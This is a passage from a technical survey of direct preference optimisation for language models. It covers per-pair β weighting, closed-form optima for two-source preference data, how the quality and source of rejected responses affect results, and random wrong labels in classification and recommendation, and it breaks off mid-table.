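SP²DPO sets a β for every pair before training begins. He and colleagues asked three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The product of the two ratings then determines β:

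β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A clear factual error with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a β of 0.22, while a debatable difference in style with ratings of 0.3 and 0.4 gets 0.06. The raters also name the type of difference, such as safety or style, but the formula does not use it. In the default version, each of the three models rates each pair under three different prompts. The method takes each model's median ratings over the prompts, converts them into a β and averages the βs over the models. For the 59,960 pairs of UltraFeedback, this requires about 540,000 ratings, but the resulting values can be reused in any number of training runs.

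Giving a pair a larger β is different from multiplying its loss by a constant, as He and colleagues prove. At the start of training, a pair with the largest value, β = 0.3, has a push of 0.15, ten times that of a pair with the smallest, β = 0.03. Adam does not cancel this difference, because it is between pairs in the same batch. But as the gap grows, the push on the pair with the larger β fades faster. The two pushes are equal at a gap of about 10, and at a gap of 20 the pair with the smaller β has a push 14 times as strong.

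He et al. describe a large β as stronger enforcement, which is accurate early in training, when the policy learns mainly from the clear comparisons. If training continues long enough, the doubtful pairs push the policy further than the clear ones. Kruzhilov's reading of β as λ/s justifies the method better. Reliable labels have a smaller noise scale s, so they should have a larger β, which means a modest gap is enough to account for them.

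The experiments compare length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Random β" draws a value for each pair uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3, and "tuned DPO" uses the best of the three fixed values.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random β | 6.02 | 39.35 | not reported | 32.02 |
| Tuned DPO | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
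| SP²DPO, default version | 6.82 | 41.02 | not reported | 34.19 |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The best version of SP²DPO beats tuned DPO on two of the four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. However, He and colleagues picked that version separately for each model from at least nine combinations of rater and prompt, using the same benchmark scores that the table reports. They picked the tuned DPO setting the same way, but from only three options. A lead of this size could easily come from the larger number of attempts. The default version, which involves no such choice, trails tuned DPO on all three models for which they report it.

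The default version beats random β on those three models by 0.8 to 2.2 points, which suggests that the ratings contain useful information. Part of that lead may come from a change in the overall level of β, since the random values average 0.165 and the rated values may have a different average. A run with β fixed at the average of the rated values would settle this. For now, the evidence supports SP²DPO as a way to come close to a tuned β without a sweep for each new model, though it requires rating the whole dataset once.

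## What the rejected responses contribute

β controls how strongly training amplifies the difference between chosen and rejected responses, but the data determine what that difference is. In many datasets the chosen response comes from one source, such as a large model, and the rejected one from another, such as a small model. The best policy for such pairs has a simple formula, which helps to explain when the quality of the rejected responses matters.

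### The optimum for two sources

Let π_w(y | x) be the probability that the first source produces response y to prompt x, and π_l(y | x) the same for the second source. Suppose the two sources draw their responses independently, and consider two particular responses, A and B. A pair with A chosen and B rejected turns up with probability π_w(A) × π_l(B), and the reverse pair with probability π_w(B) × π_l(A). When A and B meet, the odds that A is the chosen one are therefore

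π_w(A) π_l(B) / [π_w(B) π_l(A)] = [π_w(A) / π_l(A)] / [π_w(B) / π_l(B)]

These are Bradley-Terry odds in which each response has the reward log (π_w/π_l). The average loss on A and B is lowest when the margin between them equals the logarithm of these odds. A policy achieves this for every pair at once if each response's log-ratio is (1/β) × log (π_w/π_l), plus a constant for the prompt. The optimum is therefore

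π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula in this way, pair by pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives it by differentiating the loss directly (Theorem 4.3). Pan and colleagues stress that the formula does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption, though independent sources produce data that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

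The table works through a case with three possible responses, in which the rejected responses come from the reference model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of chosen responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Source of rejected responses, and reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of the two | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Optimal policy, β = 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
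| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | over 0.9999 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

At β = 1, the reference model and the rejected source cancel, and the optimal policy exactly matches the source of the chosen responses. At β = 2, the optimum lies between the two sources. Below 1, the policy gives A more often than the chosen source does. Stephan and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs. A reward function fitted to the pairs matched log (π_w/π_l), and the policy behaved as predicted at β = 1 and below.

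Because the formula assumes independence, it suits datasets that combine two separate sources better than datasets in which a judge sorts responses from one source. Suppose a model produces A and B equally often, and judges who see two of its responses prefer A to B 90% of the time. Including pairs of identical responses, A makes up 70% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the formula would give A odds of 5.4 to 1, but DPO would learn the judges' odds of 9 to 1.

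Real responses are also so long that the same two are almost never compared twice. A pair compared only once has a unanimous label, so it has no finite optimal gap. A network can approach the formula's optimum only by learning features that recur across many responses.

### The difference need not be quality

If the chosen source produces something more often than the rejected source does, the optimal policy produces it more often than the reference model does. This holds regardless of quality, because the formula has no term for it.

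Suppose 90% of the chosen responses are correct and 80% have headings, while 30% of the rejected responses are correct and 20% have headings. The reference model is correct half of the time and uses headings half of the time, and correctness is independent of headings in the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the reference model's outputs. At β = 1, the optimal policy is correct 95% of the time and uses headings 94% of the time. At β = 0.1, it uses headings almost always. If 80% of the rejected responses also had headings, the policy would still use them half of the time. Making a feature equally common in the chosen and rejected responses therefore keeps DPO from teaching it.

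The overshoot can be large, as response length illustrates. Suppose the lengths of chosen and rejected responses are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, averaging 200 and 150 words respectively, and the reference model produces responses like the rejected ones. The optimal policy's average length is then 150 + 50/β words, which is 200 at β = 1 but 650 at β = 0.1. An ordinary training run would increase length by much less, but it would do so even if the longer answers were no better.

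Stephan and colleagues ran an experiment in which the difference between chosen and rejected responses was deliberate. For each of 100 pieces of feedback, such as an instruction to answer Python questions with code alone, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer relevant questions and then revise its answers to follow the feedback. The revised answers became the chosen responses and the originals became the rejected ones. The team then measured how much each trained model's behaviour changed, both on relevant questions and on questions where the feedback did not apply.

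| Training | Improvement on relevant questions | Change on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO (DPO with added fine-tuning) | 0.563 | 0.150 |

An ideal method would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. The second column averages the size of each change regardless of direction, so a model that varied at random would also score above zero there. Even so, the new behaviour spread to unrelated questions roughly twice as much under DPO as under fine-tuning on the same revised answers. The pairs contained no examples of where the feedback should not apply. Stephan and colleagues' C3PO adds such examples by fine-tuning the model on its original answers to other questions at the same time.

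Olmo 3's rule-based pairs encouraged sycophantic agreement, which may be another instance of this. The formula predicts this result if the large Qwen model was also more agreeable than the small one.

### When one source is the reference model

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. Their argument uses the case in which the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, where the optimal policy is the distribution that the chosen responses came from. They consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than those in the training data.

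The opposite case points the other way. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the formula becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_ref(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

and everything the policy learns depends on how the rejected responses differ from its own. This case is common in practice, at least approximately, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO.

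Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, build their theory on this second case. They take the ratio of a target policy to the reference model, π*/π_ref, and rescale it to sum to 1. They call the result the differential information distribution, because it represents what the reference model would have to learn to become the target. If the target gives more probability to safe responses, for example, this distribution concentrates on safe responses. DPO recovers the target when the preference pairs encode the same information. Turning the condition around gives the ideal source of rejected responses:

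π_l(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_ref(y | x) / π*(y | x)]^β

Suppose the reference model gives a good and a bad response equal probability, and the target is 90% good. At β = 1, the ideal source of rejected responses produces the good response 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 44.5% of the time, only slightly less often than the reference model, because a small β amplifies the difference between the source and the reference model.

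Won and colleagues offer this as an answer to a disagreement. Some researchers try to make the rejected response as bad as possible, while others want it to differ only slightly from the chosen one. In Won and colleagues' account, the right distance depends on the target policy. The formula is hard to apply because it requires the target policy's probabilities, and a developer who had those would not need DPO. In their synthetic test, where the target was known, DPO did converge to it.

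### Learning from two weak sources

Under the general formula, the policy can also improve even when both sources are worse than it is. Suppose the reference model answers a type of question correctly 70% of the time, the chosen source 60% and the rejected source 40%. The ratio of the chosen source's probability to the rejected source's is 0.6/0.4 for the correct answer and 0.4/0.6 for the wrong one. At β = 1, the odds of a correct answer therefore rise by a factor of 2.25, and the optimal policy is correct 84% of the time. At β = 0.5, it is correct 92% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would pull the policy down towards 60%.

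This idea is called delta learning because the policy learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and neither has to be good in absolute terms. It contradicts the claim that the policy cannot become better than the chosen responses. That claim holds when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, but β is usually far below 1.

Delta learning works only if the two sources differ in a way that still matters for the policy. If a small model typically loses track of the question and the policy never does, training the policy to avoid this mistake doesn't improve it. The sources may also differ more in style than in accuracy, in which case the policy would learn the style.

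Olmo 3 relied on the same principle, although its chosen responses came from a fairly strong model. Fine-tuning on those responses alone had stopped helping, so the rejected ones must have added something.

### Varying one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the chosen responses matter most. They started from the Tülu 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and used prompts from two public datasets, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. For each prompt they collected five responses from various sources, which a reward model ranked as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses at β = 0.1 for two epochs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

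| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing a high-ranked rejected response with the worst one lowered the average reward score of the rejected responses by 5.3 and raised the win rate by 2.9 points. Replacing a low-ranked chosen response with the best one raised the average reward score of the chosen responses by 4.0 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Per unit of reward, changing the chosen response therefore had about five times the effect on the win rate.

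The choice of rejected response still made some difference. With the best response as the chosen one, rejecting the worst response gave the highest UltraFeedback scores on four of the five benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it gave 62.2%, while the other three choices gave between 58.6% and 59.4%.

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen response while keeping the gap in reward score between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant. With a gap of about 3.5, the pairs whose chosen responses scored higher on average gave a win rate of 33.0%, compared with 24.3% for the pairs whose chosen responses scored lower. With a gap of about 1.4, the rates were 28.4% and 21.3%.

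They then kept the same chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another set, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. This is their cleanest evidence that making rejected responses worse helps only a little, at least on AlpacaEval.

Pan and colleagues explain the small effect with the ratio formula. Two sources of rejected responses can differ greatly in how often they produce responses that the chosen source almost never produces, but the policy will avoid those responses in either case. A rejected response only has to differ enough from the chosen one to provide a signal.

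Their argument for including good responses in the data is weaker. According to Theorem 4.1, a response that never appears in the dataset keeps exactly the same probability after a training step. The proof assumes that a step can change each response's log-ratio independently, as if the policy were a table with one entry per response. It also ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example with three tokens, the third token belonged to neither response, yet its probability rose from 0.090 to 0.100 in one step. In a network with shared parameters, responses outside the data can change much more, for better or worse. Including good responses in the data is still sensible, but DPO can also raise the probability of responses that are not in the data.

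### Rejected responses from the policy itself

Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that this method is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The reason is a property of a policy's own samples. Averaged over them, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

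Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

At the start of training, every pair has a weight σ(−margin) of 0.5, so the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average. This leaves the upward push on the chosen responses, which is the supervised fine-tuning gradient multiplied by β/2. As the margins grow, the weights differ and the cancellation is no longer exact. To a first approximation, the difference adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

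The approximation replaces σ(−margin) with 0.5 − margin/4. This is accurate for small margins but reaches zero at a margin of 2, where the true weight is 0.12. The theorem therefore describes the early part of training better than a long run.

In the experiment, the two methods did almost equally well. Both used the best responses as targets.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
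|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2, fine-tuning | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-tuning | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

On UltraFeedback, ordinary offline DPO, which paired the best responses with the worst, scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, barely more than fine-tuning on the best responses alone. But it beat fine-tuning by 3.2 points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. The rejected responses therefore did contribute, mostly on benchmarks other than the one Pan and colleagues emphasise. Differences in training settings may account for part of these gains, since the fine-tuning runs used twice the learning rate.

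A policy's own samples contribute little as rejected responses when they are chosen at random, because the downward pushes on their probabilities cancel out. If a reward model is used to pick out the bad samples, the pushes fall mainly on the policy's mistakes and do not cancel.

In general, an on-policy rejected response has the advantage of showing something the policy actually does. Eliminating a type of bad answer that a model gives 20% of the time matters far more than eliminating one it gives 0.1% of the time, because it frees 20% of the model's probability rather than 0.1%. An off-policy rejected response can be full of mistakes the policy would never make, in which case it helps only if training on it generalises to the policy's own mistakes.

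Pan and colleagues tested a mixture of the two. For 10% of the UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled eight responses from the fine-tuned model and put the best of them into the pair. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and GSM8K accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. Using 20% of the prompts did not help further. With lower-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

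The gain of 4.9 points is larger than any obtained by changing the rejected response's quality, which suggests that the response's source can matter more than its quality. But the experiment may not isolate the effect of the rejected response, because in the published algorithm, a sampled response that outscores the original chosen response replaces it, and the original becomes the rejected one. However, the paper's notes on the data describe the chosen responses as the same throughout.

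### How bad a rejected response should be

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs in which both responses come from the policy. The usual method samples about five responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao and colleagues found that models generally stopped improving or got worse as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, even though sampling more should improve the chosen response.

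To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward scores (here σ is not the logistic function). They picked the responses nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest and lowest scoring. They made a separate dataset from each pair of these seven positions, which gave 21 datasets for each of four models. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 results with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one.

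| Position of the rejected response | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

All four models did best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ). They scored 0.7 to 5.0 points lower with the lowest-scoring response, and did far worse with one almost as good as the chosen response. The exact position of the best rejected response is less certain, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and each score therefore has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, everything between μ − 2σ and μ gives practically the same result.

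Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because training loss was lower on the dataset that paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one than on the other five they tracked. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 attempts is often garbled, irrelevant or otherwise broken. The policy can easily learn to recognise such answers, but it gains little from avoiding them because it hardly ever produces them.

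They recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. With 400 samples per prompt, this gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the highest of the 400 was paired with the lowest. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, it lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The method's success is therefore further evidence that the best range for rejected scores is wide.

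That difference of 7 points comes from the rejected responses alone. It need not contradict Pan and colleagues, whose worst response was the lowest-ranked of only five and so resembles the rejected response that Xiao and colleagues recommend. The two extremes that did harm in Xiao and colleagues' study, the lowest of 200 responses and one almost equal in quality to the best, have no clear counterpart in Pan and colleagues' study. Within the moderate range that both studies cover, the choice of rejected response usually has a small effect. The main exception is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lost more than 5 points as the rejected response moved from μ − 2σ to μ.

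### Near misses in mathematics

In mathematics, the choice of rejected response seems to matter more. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) looked for hard negatives, which are wrong solutions that the model treats as plausible. In one of their examples, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 note. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total as $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20.

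Lu and colleagues' automatic checker rates each solution on six types of error, including contradictions between steps, missing steps and a wrong final answer. It discards solutions that are almost perfect or completely off track. From a pool of about 600,000 solutions, they kept about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution was moderately wrong and had a clear flaw in structure or logic. For comparison, they built random pairs, requiring only that one answer was correct and the other was not.

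They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 at β = 0.1. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Model | Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruct model | None | 55.3 | 71.9 |
| | Random pairs | 54.5 | 72.6 |
| | Hard negatives | 57.2 | 74.2 |
| Same, fine-tuned on mathematics | None | 65.2 | 76.3 |
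| | Random pairs | 64.1 | 77.1 |
| | Hard negatives | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Specialised mathematics model | None | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| | Random pairs | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| | Hard negatives | 77.7 | 86.2 |

Random pairs lowered MATH accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while hard negatives raised it by 1.5 to 1.9. The scores are averages of five runs for random pairs and three for hard negatives, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7. Each loss from random pairs is small relative to this variation, but it appears in all three models.

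Lu and colleagues blame noise in the random pairs. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a wrong solution may contain mostly good steps and one mistake. Training on such a pair can penalise valid reasoning. The ratio formula suggests another reason. Random pairs may differ in length, layout and method as well as correctness, and DPO learns all of these differences. The two solutions in a near miss share most of these features, so they differ mainly in the error. Similar responses can also cause likelihood displacement, but any such effect here was too weak to cancel the gains.

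The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the rejected solutions, because the checker also influenced which solutions were chosen. The hard-negative runs also gave some pairs up to four times the weight of others, while the random runs weighted all pairs equally. A run that changed only the rejected solutions, with the same chosen solutions and equal weights, would measure their effect.

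If the effect is real, the type of task could explain why Pan and colleagues found so little of it. An AlpacaEval judge responds to qualities that a good answer displays throughout, and a model can learn most of these by imitation, as the fine-tuning result of 35.8 suggests. A mathematical solution, however, can look right throughout and still fail because of one step. A near miss shows which steps are easy to get wrong, which the chosen solution alone does not. Similarly, Won and colleagues report that general instruction-following seems to benefit from preference data whose differential information is spread over many responses, while questions that test knowledge benefit from data that concentrate it on a few.

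## Random wrong labels as rejected responses

In classification, a model picks one label from a fixed list, so any label except the true one can serve as a wrong answer. Finding near misses in mathematics, by contrast, takes an automatic checker and a large pool of solutions. The simplest construction uses the true label as the chosen response and picks the rejected one at random from the rest. With five labels, each wrong label has a one in four chance of being picked, but with only two, the rejected response is always the other label.

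Using random wrong labels as rejected responses can make DPO very close to supervised fine-tuning. Suppose there are two one-token labels, which share all the probability, and the reference model gives each 0.5. Let π_w and π_l be the trained model's probabilities for the correct and wrong labels. At β = 1 the margin is log (π_w/π_l), and σ of that margin is π_w. The DPO loss is then −log π_w, which is also the fine-tuning loss. Any difference between the two methods must come from β, from the probabilities the reference model assigns to the labels, or from how the developer picks the wrong labels.

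### The optimum for a fixed list of labels

Let p_i be the true frequency of label i for a given input. If 60% of careful readers would call a review positive, p is 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative". With K labels, a pair with i chosen and j rejected turns up with probability p_i/(K − 1), and the reverse pair with probability p_j/(K − 1). When i and j meet, the odds that i is the chosen one are therefore p_i/p_j. These are Bradley-Terry odds with a reward of log p_i, so the optimal policy is

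π(i | x) ∝ π_ref(i | x) × p_i^(1/β)

This is the ratio formula for two sources, with a rejected source that gives every label equal probability.

If the reference model gives every label the same probability, the policy matches the true label frequencies at β = 1. A smaller β gives the most common label too much probability, so at β = 0.1 the 60/40 review becomes 98/2. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

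Few reference models start at 50/50, especially after fine-tuning on the same labels. If the reference model already gives the correct 60/40 split, the optimal odds at β = 1 are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69/31, because the same evidence counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the labels. A larger β reduces the excess, but no finite β removes it. An exact match is possible only if the reference model gives the more common label too little probability. For example, if it starts at 55/45, where the odds are the square root of the true odds, β = 2 gives 60/40.

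The reference model's errors can persist in the same way. Suppose it gives label A a probability of 80%, but the correct label is B 60% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives A 73%, whereas fine-tuning on the labels would give B 60%. B becomes more likely than A only when β is below about 0.29, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives B 94%. A small β therefore helps correct the reference model's errors but makes the policy overconfident.

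### Drawing the wrong label from the model

Another method is to sample a label from the reference model, independently of the true one, and discard the pair if the two agree. The rejected source is now the reference model itself, and the optimum becomes

π(i | x) ∝ π_ref(i | x) × [p_i / π_ref(i | x)]^(1/β)

At β = 1 the reference model cancels and the policy equals p exactly. If the reference model already gives the correct 60/40 split, the true label is A and the sampled label is B in 24% of cases, and the reverse is true in another 24%. The two kinds of pair balance, so the policy doesn't change at any β. The drawback is that 52% of the examples produce no pair.

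Discarding the ties is essential. If the developer instead resamples until the label is wrong, the rejected response in a two-label task is always the other label, and the double counting returns.

Sampling rejected labels from a frozen reference model can also cause overshooting. If the reference model gives label A a probability of 70% when the true probability is 60%, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives A only 3%. Sampling from the current policy avoids this, because the sampled labels change as the policy does. With two labels, the policy's log-odds then settle at a weighted average of the true log-odds (weight 1) and the reference model's log-odds (weight β), which gives A 61% in this example.

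A third method uses the model's top label as the rejected response if that label is wrong, and a random wrong label otherwise. The table compares the optima for a task with 20 labels, where label A is correct 60% of the time and label B 40%. The reference model already has these probabilities.

| Source of the rejected label | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong label | 69% | 99% |
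| Sample from the reference model, ties discarded | 60% | 60% |
| Sample from the current policy, ties discarded | 60% | 60% |
| Reference model's mistakes, otherwise random | 11% | under 0.1% |

In the last row, A is the rejected label every time B is correct, which is 40% of the time. When A is correct, B is one of 19 possible rejected labels, so pairs with A over B make up 3% of the data. Pairs comparing the two labels therefore favour B by almost 13 to 1, although A is correct more often. Training on mistakes makes sense if the input contains information that the model failed to use, but if the case is ambiguous, it pushes the model away from its best guess.

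### When each input has only one label

The calculation assumes that each input appears many times, with labels in their true proportions. A real dataset usually contains one label per input, so the chosen label wins every comparison and the optimal margin is unlimited. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this point about automatically constructed pairs in *RosePO*, a study of language models that recommend films, books and games. Asadi and colleagues add that developers often stop training early, which in effect prevents overfitting to such one-sided labels.

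Shared parameters partly restore the original calculation, because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose 60% of a group of inputs are labelled A and 40% are labelled B, and the network cannot distinguish between them. If the reference model is undecided, the learning rate is 1 and each logit is a separate parameter, an average training step adds 2β × (0.6 − σ(β × gap)) to the gap between the two log-ratios. At β = 0.1, the policy reaches 60% for A after about 20 steps, 83% after 100 and 98% after 1,000. The correct probability is 60%, so the policy becomes overconfident if training continues past about 20 steps, and the result depends on when training stops. If the network learns to distinguish every input, the gap for each one has no finite end point.

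Liao and colleagues replace the unlimited margin with a finite target for each pair. A small conventional recommender, SASRec, estimates the probability that the user would pick the chosen item, s_w, and the rejected item, s_l. Their loss is conservative DPO with a separate error rate for each pair:

e = exp(s_l) / [exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)]

The loss is lowest when the margin equals log((1 − e)/e), which simplifies to s_w − s_l. If SASRec gives the preferred item a probability of 0.5 and the rejected item 0.1, this target margin is 0.4. No pair can have a target above 1. If SASRec gives the rejected item the higher probability, the target is negative and the loss reverses the label.

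### What a random wrong label wastes

If an exam question has five options and only one of the wrong ones is plausible, a randomly chosen rejected answer will be the plausible one in just one pair out of four. The other three pairs compare the right answer with one the model would hardly ever choose.

These easy pairs still help a little. If each logit is a separate parameter, a pair with the distractor raises the right answer's logit by s and lowers the distractor's by s, widening the gap between them by 2s. An easy pair raises the right answer's logit by s but leaves the distractor's unchanged, so the gap grows by s. At the start of training, a random pair widens the gap by 1.25s on average, five-eighths as much as a pair chosen to include the distractor.

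In a real network the waste probably grows as training continues. The network may learn to reject implausible answers to many questions from one clue, such as an option being off topic, so the margins on these easy pairs can rise quickly. At β = 1 the easy pairs then contribute almost nothing, though they make up three-quarters of the data. At β = 0.1 they keep their weight much longer and continue to push down options whose probability is already negligible.

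### Random and self-generated wrong answers in recommendation

The most direct evidence comes from recommendation, where items serve as labels. Each prompt lists the items a user has watched, read or played and some candidates for the next one. The correct answer is the item the user picked next. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this task, then trained it on preference pairs built in four ways.

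In the "self-hard" pairs, the rejected response was an item that the fine-tuned model had ranked above the correct one. If the model's first choice was already correct, the rejected response was a random item. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct item first in a test with 20 random candidates. All the preference runs used the loss with separate error rates, not plain DPO.

| Rejected item | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) | Steam (games) |
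|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 46.74% | 51.65% | 51.05% |
| Random | 46.32% | 52.85% | 52.83% |
| Most similar to the user's history | 44.00% | 53.14% | 51.21% |
| Sampled by popularity | 47.58% | 53.28% | 52.61% |
| Self-hard | 50.53% | 53.98% | 53.22% |

Self-hard pairs did best on all three datasets, beating random ones by 4.2, 1.1 and 0.4 points. The largest lead is on MovieLens, the smallest dataset. It has 943 sequences, and a tenth of them form the test set, so its scores have a sampling error of about 5 points. The error is about 2.0 points for Goodreads and 1.4 for Steam. Averaging five training runs, as Liao and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this error if every run uses the same test sequences. The lead on all three datasets is some evidence for self-hard pairs, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain. The advantage may also be diluted, since the self-hard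 dataset contains random pairs wherever the model was already right.

The two middle strategies had another purpose. Rejecting popular items was meant to make the model recommend less popular ones, and rejecting items that resemble the user's history was meant to make it rely less on resemblance. Both worked, as expected from the ratio formula. But popularity and resemblance also help predict what people will pick, which probably explains why accuracy sometimes fell.

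In a comparison of loss functions, plain DPO scored below fine-tuning alone on all three datasets, with 44.84%, 50.92% and 46.69%. Liao and colleagues blame noisy labels, since a user might well have liked the rejected item. The calculation for pairs built on a model's mistakes also predicts this kind of harm. Conservative DPO, which uses one error rate for every pair, scored 48.21%, 51.31% and 47.44%, better than fine-tuning alone on MovieLens but worse on Goodreads and Steam.

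DPO with an added likelihood term reached 50.11%, 53.44% and 52.93%, within 0.6 points of the full method on every dataset. This suggests that falling probabilities for the correct items were at least as much of a problem as noisy labels. Liao and colleagues also list a weight of 0.2 taken from the work that introduced this likelihood term, although their own formula does not include the term. If their method used the term, the separate error rates may explain less of the improvement.

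### Several wrong answers at once

A developer can also make it more likely that a plausible wrong answer is included by using several at a time. Three random wrong options out of four include the distractor in three cases out of four. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extend the DPO loss to this case. Writing r for the implicit rewards, their Softmax-DPO loss is

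loss = −log { exp(r_w) / [exp(r_w) + Σ_l exp(r_l)] }

where the sum runs over the rejected items. With one rejected item it is ordinary DPO. When the wrong labels are random, its optimum is the same as for single pairs, because the probability that label i is the correct one in a given group is p_i divided by the group's total. If the group contains every label, β is 1 and the reference model is undecided, the loss is once more the fine-tuning loss.

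The benefit is in how training reaches that optimum. Each rejected item's share of the downward push is proportional to exp(r_l). At β = 1, three items with log-ratios of −3, −1 and 0 get shares of 4%, 26% and 71%. The largest share goes to the item whose probability has fallen least relative to the reference model. Chen and colleagues describe this, less exactly, as an automatic focus on hard negatives. They point out that the implicit reward measures absolute preference only when the reference model is close to uniform, which it generally isn't after fine-tuning. At the first step every reward is 0, so all the rejected items get equal shares, however plausible they are.

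*Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the implicit rewards of the rejected responses. The average can hide a rejected response whose implicit reward is higher than the chosen one's. Suppose the chosen response's implicit reward is 5 above those of two rejected responses and 1 below that of a third. The average margin is 3, so the pair's weight is only 0.05. In Softmax-DPO the weight is 0.73, and nearly all of the downward push falls on the third response.

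Chen and colleagues compared training with one random wrong item to training with three, used either as separate DPO pairs or together in one Softmax-DPO loss. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations.

| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
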